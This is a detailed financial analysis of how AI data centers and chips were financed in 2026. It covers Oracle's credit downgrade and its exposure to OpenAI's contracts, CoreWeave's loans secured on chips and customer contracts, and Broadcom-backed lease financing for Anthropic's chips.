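On July 9, 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating from BBB to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* reports that S&P called OpenAI a "key credit risk". If OpenAI failed, Oracle would have more capacity than it could fill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use some of their spare machines for their own products, although S&P thought OpenAI's failure would hurt them badly too, according to 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*.

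S&P's analysts agreed that Oracle's finances did not currently meet the standard for investment grade. They kept its investment-grade rating because they expected Oracle to be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five" of its contracts. The one-gigawatt example follows the same pattern, which holds only if customers keep paying for all five years.

Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, thinks the rating is too generous. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, points out that S&P expects Oracle's debt to rise 412 percent between 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs to rise only 271 percent. Koharki concludes that S&P must be assuming a large fall in interest rates. The gap could also arise because S&P counts leases that have not begun as debt, and Oracle pays nothing on those yet. Koharki's stronger point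 is that the analysts themselves had little confidence in their forecasts beyond 2027. They called Oracle a "show me" story, yet the rating relies on those later years.

Bond investors were already charging Oracle more. Insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 0.37 percent of the insured amount per year in July 2025, 1.5 percent that November and more than 2 percent by September 2026, a level last seen in the 2008 financial crisis. Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5 percent in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). Another S&P downgrade would lower Oracle's rating to junk, and investors whose rules allow only investment-grade bonds might have to sell their Oracle bonds.

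### Which promises bind OpenAI

OpenAI's announcements differ in legal force, but news reports often add them all together. The largest total for its signed contracts comes from a small newsletter, AIStockWire, whose *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) put it at $730.4 billion in November 2026.

| Legal strength | What it obliges OpenAI to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
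| Signed contract, cancellation terms not public | Buy computing, with unknown rights to leave | $688 billion, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft |
| Signed contract, partly cancelable | Buy computing, with some right to leave | $42.4 billion with CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras |
| Option | Nothing unless OpenAI chooses to buy | Any purchases above a contract's minimum; no public total |
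| Letter of intent | Usually to keep negotiating | Nvidia's September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
| Stated ambition | Nothing | The $500 billion Stargate budget and OpenAI's spending targets |

The $730.4 billion figure probably overstates what OpenAI must pay, because AIStockWire counts some contracts at their maximum value, including purchases that OpenAI may be free not to make. A larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI can cancel its contracts. Its suppliers' filings don't show whether it can, and OpenAI has not yet published a share-sale filing that would disclose the terms. The Oracle contract could be strictly take-or-pay, or it could let OpenAI withdraw from sites that open late.

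Even a strict contract is worth only what OpenAI can pay. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt in June 2026 and was spending just $46 million a quarter on property and equipment. If OpenAI ran out of money, Oracle could sue for the unpaid rent but would find few physical assets to claim. It might recover more by agreeing to lower payments.

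### From $1.4 trillion to $856 billion

In late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030. In July, its planned compute spending reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). The Financial Times revealed in September that a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal put the figure at $856 billion.

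| Date of figure | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026, press report | $750 billion | To 2030 | $150 billion |
| July 2026, presentation | $856 billion | 2026–2030 | $171 billion |

The averages assume that each target for 2030 covers five years. February's figure was less than half the previous one, but much of the drop came from counting fewer years. By July, the planned average was almost back to the 2025 level. An eight-year plan would probably also have put more of the spending in its later years, so OpenAI may now intend to spend more by 2030 than it intended when the headline figure was $1.4 trillion.

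Part of the latest increase may come from a change in what OpenAI counts. The February figure covered computing, while the July figure also covered infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

OpenAI's revenue is much smaller. In 2025 it had revenue of $13 billion and spent $34 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). In July it expected revenue of about $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

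Investors have covered such losses so far. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If investors pay the full amount, the losses for 2026 and 2027 will use about 70 percent of it. By then, the payments to Oracle would be approaching their full size.

### The arithmetic for 2028

OpenAI has not published yearly figures for its plan, but steady growth between the known numbers gives a rough picture of 2028, when the Oracle contract should be well under way:

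- **Revenue:** Growing from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030 takes 77 percent a year, which gives about $112 billion in 2028.
- **Computing:** Spending that starts at about $50 billion in 2026 has to grow about 65 percent a year to total $856 billion by 2030. That gives about $135 billion in 2028, of which Oracle's average share is $60 billion.
- **Gap:** Computing alone costs $23 billion more than all of OpenAI's revenue, before it pays any salaries.

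If revenue grew 50 percent a year instead, it would reach only $81 billion in 2028. The gap would widen to $54 billion, and Oracle's $60 billion would take about three-quarters of revenue.

OpenAI could cover $54 billion by selling about 6 percent of the company at its $852 billion valuation. But slower growth would probably lower the valuation, so OpenAI would have to sell a larger share just when it needed the most money. It could also borrow, or drop the parts of its plan not yet under contract. As a last resort, it could ask suppliers to wait for payment. Oracle would find that hard to accept because it would still have to pay its own lenders and landlords.

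The actual gap is probably larger because OpenAI has many other costs. In July it projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026–2030. If that total still holds, and $85 billion of it falls in 2026 and 2027 as now expected, the outflow would average about $64 billion a year from 2028 to 2030.

### The companies' replies and what has happened since

Oracle's main reply is that customers are paying for more of the equipment themselves. In June 2026 it said its large AI contracts included $75 billion of prepaid and customer-supplied hardware. Its finance chief, Hilary Maxson, said in September that the "vast majority" of that quarter's new orders, worth more than $30 billion, would need no additional capital from Oracle. This is a good answer to the worry that each new contract adds to Oracle's debt, but a weaker one for the OpenAI contract, which Oracle signed a year earlier and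 for which it has already taken on loans and leases.

Altman defended OpenAI's spending in November 2025, during a dispute over whether the federal government should guarantee such investments. He argued that having too little computing was a more likely and more serious danger to OpenAI than having too much. OpenAI could also point to its July projections, in which expected cash burn for 2026–2030 had fallen from $305 billion to $278 billion in two months. Stan explains that burn can fall while spending rises because partners finance much of the construction. Oracle is one of those partners, so the lower projection offers its lenders little reassurance.

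So far, Oracle has been able to deliver. Between June and August 2026, it opened 850 MW of data center capacity, and its cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $7.4 billion. But Reuters also reported that investors were worried about delays at Stargate, where builders have had trouble with labor, permits and power. If a site opens late, OpenAI starts paying later, while Oracle may already be paying interest on the equipment.

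Raising money has become harder for OpenAI's backers. 董 reports that SoftBank tried to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares but settled for $6 billion because lenders could not agree on their value. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, but has reportedly put off the sale until 2027. Utilities are also asking whether data center companies can pay. Wisconsin's regulator set new credit requirements for data center operators in one utility's territory, and Oracle sued over them in the weeks before its downgrade, according to Milwaukee NNS.

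None of these events tests the contract in the years when most of the money falls due. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) models how different generations of AI hardware would fare if prices for AI services fell. Equipment bought in 2028 and 2029 is the most exposed if cheap open models lower the prices of the best closed ones. If memory chips also stay scarce, owners would have to sell 21 to 38 percent of their output at premium prices to break even, more than the 10 to 20 percent Matsuoka considers plausible. If premium prices hold up, owners of the same equipment would need to sell only 10 to 17 percent at those prices, and hardware bought in 2026 would do worst.

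These results depend on assumed prices and on one researcher's view of how much customers will pay for the best models. They also describe the whole market, but Oracle's rent is fixed by contract, so falling prices would hurt OpenAI first. They would hurt Oracle only once OpenAI could no longer pay or chose not to renew.

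## CoreWeave: loans secured on chips and customer contracts

CoreWeave, a neocloud that listed its shares in March 2025, does much of its borrowing through separate companies. Each company's lenders get a claim on a set of AI chips and on the customer contracts that pay for them. CoreWeave borrows this way because it lacks the investment-grade rating that Oracle can rely on to finance the equipment it buys for OpenAI. All three main rating agencies class CoreWeave's debt as junk.

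Collateral makes a large difference to CoreWeave's borrowing costs. At the start of December 2026, its bonds due in 2032, which have no collateral behind them, yielded about 16 percent. The company was offering lenders about 7.6 percent on a new loan backed by a contract with Meta, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026).

### How the loans work

In a *delayed-draw term loan*, lenders commit the full sum at the start and pay it out in portions as the borrower needs it. CoreWeave signed one for $8.5 billion on March 30, 2026. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the U.S. securities regulator, and CoreWeave's announcement set out most of the steps:

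1. A special purpose vehicle called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII borrows the money and buys the chips and servers for one customer contract.
2. The vehicle can draw on the loan until June 2027. It pays 0.5 percent a year on whatever it has not yet drawn. It can borrow about $7.5 billion at first and the last $1 billion only when the equipment reaches "stabilization", which normally means that the machines are running and earning rent.
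3. The customer's payments go into an account at a bank named in the loan agreement. Interest and repayments come out first, and CoreWeave gets what is left.
4. If the vehicle defaults, the lenders can take nearly everything it owns, including the chips. They can also take the vehicle itself, because its shares are part of the collateral.

The right to take over the whole vehicle could be worth more than the chips alone, because the lender may be able to keep the machines running for the same customer. Chips removed from a data center earn nothing until someone installs them elsewhere.

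*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that in each, the deal's cash pays that deal's loan first. An earlier loan also has a "cash trap" clause that names OpenAI. Such clauses usually stop cash from reaching the parent company if the customer gets into trouble.

Lenders also test whether the contract brings in enough money:

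**debt service coverage = cash left after running costs ÷ interest and repayments due**

The $8.5 billion loan requires a ratio of at least 1.15, so a vehicle at that minimum could lose 13 percent of its cash and still make its payments. A $3.1 billion loan that CoreWeave took out in May requires 1.35, which allows for a fall of 26 percent, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) for that deal. Lenders accepted the smaller margin on the $8.5 billion loan, where they trusted the customer more.

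None of this protects lenders if CoreWeave fails to deliver. Under the customer contracts that CoreWeave has filed, customers have to pay only for the computing they receive (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). Hyperion's bondholders are better protected, because Meta owes them full rent from June 2029 even if the buildings are late.

### A loan on Meta's contract and a loan on CoreWeave's guarantee

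In August 2026 CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan on quite different terms. CoreWeave (2026) announced its main features, and *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds others from the company's filings.

| | March loan | August loan |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $8.5 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customers | Meta | A group of AI, financial and technology companies |
| Ratings | A3 and A (low), investment grade | Ba2 and BB+, high yield |
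| Interest | Benchmark + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | Benchmark + 5.50 points |
| Effective rate | 7% | 11% |
| Share of cost financed | Not announced | 70% of the cost of the chips |
| CoreWeave's guarantee | Only for "bad acts" | Yes |
| Final repayment | March 2032 | July 2031 |
| Length of customer contracts | At least as long as the loan | About three years on average |

The benchmark is SOFR, an average of the rates banks and funds pay to borrow overnight against U.S. government bonds. The effective rate also includes the loan's upfront costs, spread over its life.

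*Recourse* is the lenders' right to claim against the parent company if the borrower cannot pay. The March loan gives lenders almost no recourse, because CoreWeave would have to pay only for specified misconduct, which in such loans usually means acts like fraud. The August lenders can pursue CoreWeave for the whole debt, yet they charge four percentage points more. On $2.6 billion, that adds about $104 million in interest in the first year.

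The lenders evidently relied more on Meta's promise to pay than on CoreWeave's. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) values the Meta contracts behind the March loan at $19 billion or more. The filing implies that the average dollar borrowed stays outstanding for a little over three years, so repaying $8.5 billion at about 5.9 percent should take roughly $10 billion, including interest. That leaves about $9 billion for electricity, buildings, staff and profit.

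No figure is available for the share of the cost that the March loan covers, but CoreWeave's other loans give a range. One advances 90 percent of the cost for one class of customer contract and 75 percent for another. Cape Fear Advisors notes that these classes reportedly correspond to Microsoft and OpenAI. CoreWeave said in November that its next investment-grade loan would cover more than 90 percent.

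That loan closed in early December. 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) reports that it raised $4.35 billion for six years, secured on chips that CoreWeave is installing for Meta, and that investors placed orders for more than $10 billion. Having Meta as the customer was still enough to attract lenders, but they charged 3 percentage points over the benchmark, compared with 2.25 in March. They may have wanted a higher rate because the loan financed such a high share of the cost, or because CoreWeave's own debts had grown.

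### A five-year loan on three-year contracts

CoreWeave's earlier delayed-draw loans were backed by customer contracts that lasted until the debt was due. The August loan was the first to come due after its contracts end. If a vehicle buys chips for 100, borrows 70 of that at 9 percent, and repays the loan in five equal yearly installments, each installment is 18.0.

| End of year | Still owed |
|---|---|
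| 0 | 70.0 |
| 1 | 58.3 |
| 2 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 0 |

The customer leaves after year three, with about 32 still owed. The vehicle then has three ways to repay its lenders:

- It can rent the chips out again. The new rent has to leave 18.0 a year after running costs for two more years. If the first contract just met a coverage ratio of 1.35, it left 24.3 a year, so the new one can bring in 26 percent less.
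- It can sell the chips at once for at least 31.7 percent of what they cost.
- It can rent them out for one more year at 18.0 and then sell them for 16.5.

The August loan has similar terms. CoreWeave borrows 70 percent of the cost of the chips and repays it in 54 monthly payments from February 2027 to July 2031. If the payments are equal and the customers' contracts start when repayment does, CoreWeave still owes about 27 percent of the chips' cost when an average contract ends in early 2030. If the contracts start six months before repayment, it owes about 35 percent when an average contract ends. For the full $2.6 billion loan, the remaining debt is $1.0 billion to $1.3 billion. To keep paying it, CoreWeave would need about $60 million a month from new or renewed contracts, after running costs.

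These sums assume that all the contracts end on the same day. They will actually end at different times, which gives CoreWeave longer to find customers but also means some of the risk comes before 2030. The loan agreement lets CoreWeave renew with the existing customers or rent the capacity to others, subject to conditions.

CoreWeave accepts this gap because it can charge higher rents on short contracts. A three-year customer paying $20 million per megawatt each year pays $60 million per megawatt in total. A five-year customer paying $12 million a year pays the same total but takes two years longer. A lender could therefore be just as safe with the shorter contract if it collected the money as fast as the customer paid it.

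Under the August loan's schedule, it does not. In the example, a coverage ratio of 1.35 leaves a surplus of 6.3 a year, or 18.9 over three years. If the lenders kept this surplus, the exposed debt would fall from 32 to about 13. If they let CoreWeave take it, they must rely on CoreWeave's guarantee to recover it.

The May loan gives a rough idea of what lenders charged for the gap. CoreWeave guaranteed that loan too, and it had the same two ratings as the August loan (CoreWeave, 2026), but its contracts lasted as long as the debt and it cost one percentage point less. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) notes that the ratings did not reflect the difference in price. In the example, one extra point adds up to about 2.2 over five years, or 7 percent of the 32 exposed after year three. If the gap explains the whole difference, the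 lenders did not expect to lose much on it. CoreWeave similarly presents the August loan as a sign of confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips.

### How long chips keep their value

In its accounts, CoreWeave spreads the cost of its computing equipment over six years, a practice called *depreciation*. Until 2023 it used five years, and it justified the change by citing better hardware, software and data center design. The hyperscalers also use five or six years.

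The choice has a large effect on reported profit. Spread over six years, $10 billion of chips costs a company $1.67 billion a year, compared with $2.5 billion a year over four years. The $830 million difference is about what CoreWeave would earn in annual operating income at its rate for the third quarter of 2026. The investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, argued in 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last longer than they do.

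Advait Arun, a researcher at the Center for Public Enterprise, told Hughes (2026), in *Data center financing*, that nobody has established how long the chips last and that it could be as little as three years. Nvidia and AMD also release new chips every year, which lowers the resale value of the old ones. Arun argues that lenders cannot measure the risk they are taking if nobody knows what the chips are worth as collateral.

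Burry's complaint can be right without any lender losing money, because lenders depend on the cash the chips bring in and the price they would sell for, not on their value in the accounts. After three years on a six-year schedule, CoreWeave's books would value the chips in the example at 50, more than the 32 owed, but the lenders would get 50 only if a buyer paid that much.

Recent resale prices are lower than that. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), from a firm that follows the trade in used hardware, reported in April that used Nvidia A100 chips sold for $2,800 to $4,500, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. The chips had kept between 19 and 45 percent of their price, or about 29 percent if the middle of each range is typical. If the lenders in the example sold at 29 percent, they would fall slightly short, and at 19 percent they would lose about 40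 percent of what they were owed.

Newer chips may hold their value better than the A100, because a buyer in 2023 was paying for a design Nvidia had introduced three years earlier. But a lender selling in a hurry could get less than the going price. The chips behind the August loan cost about $3.7 billion. At 29 percent of cost, they would sell for $1.1 billion, a quarter of Standard Mobile Company's estimate for all the business AI chips that upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026.

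Rental prices are more encouraging. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported, using data from the trading platform Ornn, that the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour on September 7, 2026, up 22 percent in a month. The newer B200 rented for $6.75. Companies were apparently renting older chips because they could not get enough of the newest ones. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The transaction price is the better guide to what an owner can earn.

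October's rent of $2.74 an hour is well above what the owner needs to repay a lender. Suppose an H100 and its share of the server and network cost $40,000 new, use 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, and are rented for 80 percent of the hours in a year. In the fourth year of the 9 percent loan, the owner must pay the lender $7,200. Space and electricity add about $3,300 at the rates used for Oracle. The owner therefore needs about $1.50 for each hour rented, plus something for staff and repairs. Rents could fall by more than 40 percent from October's level before the owner struggled to make the loan payments. At $2.74, the chip would earn enough to repay the remaining debt in about ten months.

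CoreWeave is still renting out older chips. It has rented out A100s until 2029, nine years after the model came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, though the chips may be newer than the model. Cape Fear Advisors reports that one such renewal was for three years on terms similar to a typical one-year contract, so the customer did not get the usual discount for a longer commitment.

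Used chips can sell for low prices even while rents are healthy, because a buyer still has to find power, cooling and a network for them, and those are in short supply. This makes it important to lenders that someone else can keep the machines running if CoreWeave cannot. *AI Compute Infrastructure* (2026), by the rating agency KBRA, lists the ease of replacing the operator among the things to check in such loans, along with re-leasing and resale value.

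The companies argue that demand for old chips will last. Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls the company's hardware a durable, productive asset that is in high demand among renters. Huang has an interest in this view, since Nvidia sells the chips and owns shares in CoreWeave. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues more specifically that older chips could stay in use running open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented machines. The cheapest suitable model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs, and users who care mainly about cost do not need the latest chips. However, Ornn's lowest cost estimates assume that machines are never idle, which few owners achieve.

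All of this evidence comes from a year of shortage. The rents of 2026 show that a four-year-old chip can earn good money when computing is scarce, but they are weak evidence of what it would earn when computing is plentiful. Most of the August loan's contracts will probably end around 2029 and 2030, after builders have added many gigawatts of newer machines. A newer chip that does the same work with less electricity can make an old one unprofitable even if the old one still works.

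Lenders have not had to settle the question because they require repayment before the six years are up. CoreWeave pays off its guaranteed loans in about four and a half years. Although SpaceX has an investment-grade rating, its December 2026 chip lease requires it to pay 15 percent of the cost upfront and the rest within 4.75 years, at 8.28 percent. The borrower keeps any value the chips have after that, and bears most of the risk that they will be worthless.

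### What remains with CoreWeave

CoreWeave is growing fast and losing money. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, gives its results for the third quarter of 2026:

| | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year |
| Operating income | $207 million |
| Interest | $846 million |
| Net loss | $709 million |
| Debt at the end of September | $46.9 billion |
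| Backlog at the end of September | $132.5 billion |

Interest was four times operating income. Operating income understates the cash available to pay lenders, because it is measured after depreciation, which uses no cash in the quarter. Depreciation still matters for how long CoreWeave can keep going, since it will eventually have to replace its chips.

CoreWeave's immediate difficulty is that it has to build capacity before customers pay for it. Demand is strong enough that its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out" (Fortune, 2026). The company planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026, nearly three times its expected revenue. It says that loans tied to customer contracts can cover 70 to 100 percent of such spending. If they covered 70 percent of this year's, CoreWeave would have to find about $11 billion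 elsewhere.

Customers provide some of the money upfront. CoreWeave said that 70 percent of its deals in 2026 included prepayments, and in November it expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months. As at Oracle, this money reduces what customers pay later. In loans whose terms are public, lenders therefore subtract it when they value a contract.

The figures for 2026 suggest that CoreWeave is using most of its new debt to expand, though Arun worries that it is borrowing to pay off old debt. By the start of December the company had raised $29 billion of debt that year, less than it planned to spend on buildings and equipment. But repayments are growing. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that, at the third quarter's pace, 43 to 62 percent of the principal due in 2027 would fall outside the loans tied to individual deals. The parent company would have to pay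 that from the cash it receives from the deals, new share sales or further borrowing.

Lenders to the parent company are last in line for the customers' money, which helps explain why they want a yield of 16 percent. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in November that the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at such yields through 2027. That leaves it more dependent on prepayments and on loans like the one in August. CoreWeave guaranteed that loan, but the lenders are most likely to need the guarantee when CoreWeave is least able to pay. If rents for older chips fall sharply around 2030, CoreWeave will also be earning less on its other expiring contracts, and the lenders to its other vehicles will have first claim on the cash those vehicles bring in.

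## Anthropic's chips and data centers: debt backed by Broadcom and Google

In Anthropic's largest chip financing of early 2026, investors agreed in June to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The deal resembles a CoreWeave loan but has a much stronger guarantor, Broadcom, which produces the chips and promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Other companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover some of the rent on them.

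Broadcom and Google earn more when Anthropic installs more of these chips, so each has a reason to support a customer with a short financial record. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the loans to a construction plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The support is a form of circular financing, although the two companies pay under these guarantees only if a tenant defaults.

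### From the lenders to the racks

The chips are *tensor processing units* (TPUs), AI processors that Google designs and Broadcom produces. They come in racks, along with networking equipment. The investment firm Apollo led the lending together with Blackstone, and Apollo (2026) announced that the deal would supply more than 1 GW of computing. The money moves as follows:

1. A unit of Apollo called Atlas SP Partners owns a special purpose vehicle, into which it has put $800 million.
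2. The vehicle borrows the rest from investors and buys the racks. The lenders pay in about 16 releases over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. That averages about $2.2 billion per release. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the racks serve as collateral, and Broadcom's promise takes effect.

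Paying in stages protects the lenders, because the debt grows only as fast as the collateral. Beignet, by contrast, borrowed the full $27.3 billion for Hyperion more than three years before Meta owes any rent.

The owner's money gives the lenders almost no protection. Atlas put in $800 million, about 2 percent of the vehicle's funds, while Hyperion's owners put in 10 percent of theirs. If the racks lost 3 percent of their value, they would be worth less than the debt.

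None of the parties has published the rent, but the size of the debt allows a rough estimate. If the vehicle repaid all $34.5 billion in equal yearly installments over five years, at an average rate of 6 percent, it would need $8.2 billion a year. For comparison, Anthropic's entire computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. The rent could be somewhat lower because the lenders also count on the chips still having some value at the end, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*.

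### Who bought which debt

The vehicle's debt has three tranches.

| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Place in line | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | U.S. Treasury yield + 1 point | Senior | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Senior | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Junior, after A1 and A2 | No |

A group of banks bought A1. The buyers of A2 included Athene, an insurer that Apollo owns. Insurers owe their customers money many years ahead, so they like to hold safe debt that will cover those payments. Both senior tranches had private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, according to 董, although Anthropic itself had no public rating in March.

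Apollo therefore owns the vehicle, is its lead lender, and is the parent of an insurer that bought the debt. A price that Apollo agreed with itself would be poor evidence of what the debt is worth, but Quartz (2026) reported that other investors bought about half of it, so outsiders also found the terms acceptable.

### What Broadcom's support is worth

The rates on A2 and B give a rough price for Broadcom's promise. If A2 had cost as much as B, the extra interest would have been:

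**(8.5% − 5.75%) × $24 billion = $660 million a year**

This figure applies while all $24 billion is outstanding. If the vehicle repaid the debt in equal installments over five years, the savings would total about $2 billion.

Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because A2's investors have two advantages over B's, Broadcom's protection and first claim on the rent and the racks. Senior lenders would accept a lower rate than junior ones even without Broadcom's protection. If seniority explains half the gap, Broadcom's support is worth $330 million a year.

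The gap may be slightly wider than it looks. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic* cites a Financial Times report that the junior notes were offered at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, while Bloomberg reported that they sold at full price. A discount of 1 to 2 cents would raise the buyers' return by roughly half a percentage point a year, and the upper limit to about $780 million.

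The limit also holds only if lenders would have supplied $24 billion at 8.5 percent without Broadcom's promise, but they lent only $4.5 billion on those terms. Many insurers and banks can hold little debt below investment grade, so a much larger tranche without that promise might have required a higher rate or attracted too few buyers. In that case, the promise also determined how many chips Anthropic could get in 2026 and 2027, which made it worth more to Anthropic than the interest it saved.

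The junior rate can also be used to estimate how likely lenders thought a default was. If a default would cost B's investors everything and A2's investors nothing, the extra interest on B would compensate for a default risk of about 2.5 percent a year, or 12 percent over five years. Investors usually want to be paid for uncertainty as well as for expected losses, so their estimate of the risk was probably lower. But if they expected to get half their money back after a default, the same extra interest would compensate for a risk of about 5 percent a year.

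### If Anthropic stopped paying for the chips

Broadcom's obligation begins once Anthropic has missed rent for a set period. The vehicle then sells the racks to repay its lenders, and Broadcom pays whatever is still owed on A1 and A2. Broadcom can instead take over the lease, which would keep the racks running and might cost it less. Broadcom disclosed in its quarterly report that its exposure will rise as racks arrive, fall as Anthropic pays rent, and never exceed $29 billion.

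The Paypers describes a narrower promise, to cover missed interest. Broadcom describes a promise to cover the customer's lease obligations over five years. This fits the wider version better, because the rent has to repay the loans as well as cover the interest.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle owes the full $34.5 billion, and the racks and the lease together bring in 60 percent of that:

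- **Recovered:** 60% × $34.5 billion = $20.7 billion.
- **Senior investors:** A1 and A2 are owed $30 billion. They receive all of the $20.7 billion and are still short by $9.3 billion.
- **Broadcom:** It pays the missing $9.3 billion.
- **Junior investors:** B's investors lose their whole $4.5 billion.

Other recovery rates divide the loss differently:

| Share recovered | Amount recovered | B's investors receive | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lose |
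|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $34.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | $31.1 billion | $1.1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | $20.7 billion | 0 | $9.3 billion | 0 |
| 40% | $13.8 billion | 0 | $16.2 billion | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | $29 billion | $1 billion |

B's investors lose everything once the recovery falls below 87 percent. The senior investors' main risk is that Broadcom might not pay, because the $29 billion cap would cause them losses only if the racks and the lease brought in less than $1 billion.

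The vehicle will probably never owe the full $34.5 billion at once, because Anthropic will have paid rent on the first racks for about a year before the last ones arrive. If the releases are spread evenly and each is repaid over five years, the debt that Broadcom supports would peak at about $27 billion. This may be why Broadcom could set its cap below the $30 billion face value of the two senior tranches.

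A default after three years would cost Broadcom much less. On the same repayment schedule, the vehicle would owe about $15 billion, $13 billion of it senior. If the racks sold for 29 percent of their original cost, about what used Nvidia A100 chips fetched in April 2026, Broadcom would owe roughly $3 billion. At 19 percent, the bottom of the A100 range, it would owe about $6 billion.

Used TPUs may be harder to sell than used Nvidia chips. Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centers, so fewer companies have software that runs on them, and there is little record of resale prices. But Google itself uses TPUs on a huge scale and would be an obvious buyer.

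Broadcom could afford the $9.3 billion it would owe in the 60 percent case, since its operations brought in $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended on May 3, 2026. Paying $29 billion would be much harder, because the company had $19.6 billion of cash and $66.7 billion of debt.

Broadcom would also probably have to pay at a bad time. About 45 percent of its revenue comes from its five largest end customers, and a slump that ruined Anthropic would hurt some of the others. Broadcom also had $128 billion of binding purchase commitments in May, mainly for inventory and nearly all due in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It would owe that money even if its customers bought fewer chips. Broadcom warns investors that backstops could harm its finances and reduce its flexibility.

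### Broadcom's later promises to Anthropic's lenders

In October 2026 Broadcom repeated the arrangement on a larger scale. Its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new special purpose vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging a "first lien" loan, which has the first claim on the collateral. Blackstone has committed to provide a "second lien" loan, which ranks behind the first.

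Broadcom again backs only the lenders with the first claim on the collateral, through a residual value guarantee equal to the first-lien loan. The announcement does not divide the $63 billion between the two loans. If the first-lien loan makes up 87 percent of the total, as the senior tranches did in June, the new guarantee covers about $55 billion.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend its own money to Anthropic. *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the loan, which Anthropic disclosed in its filing to sell shares. Anthropic warned in the filing that the loan could create conflicts of interest. As both a supplier and a large lender, Broadcom might, for example, press Anthropic to keep renting its chips when a competitor's would be cheaper.

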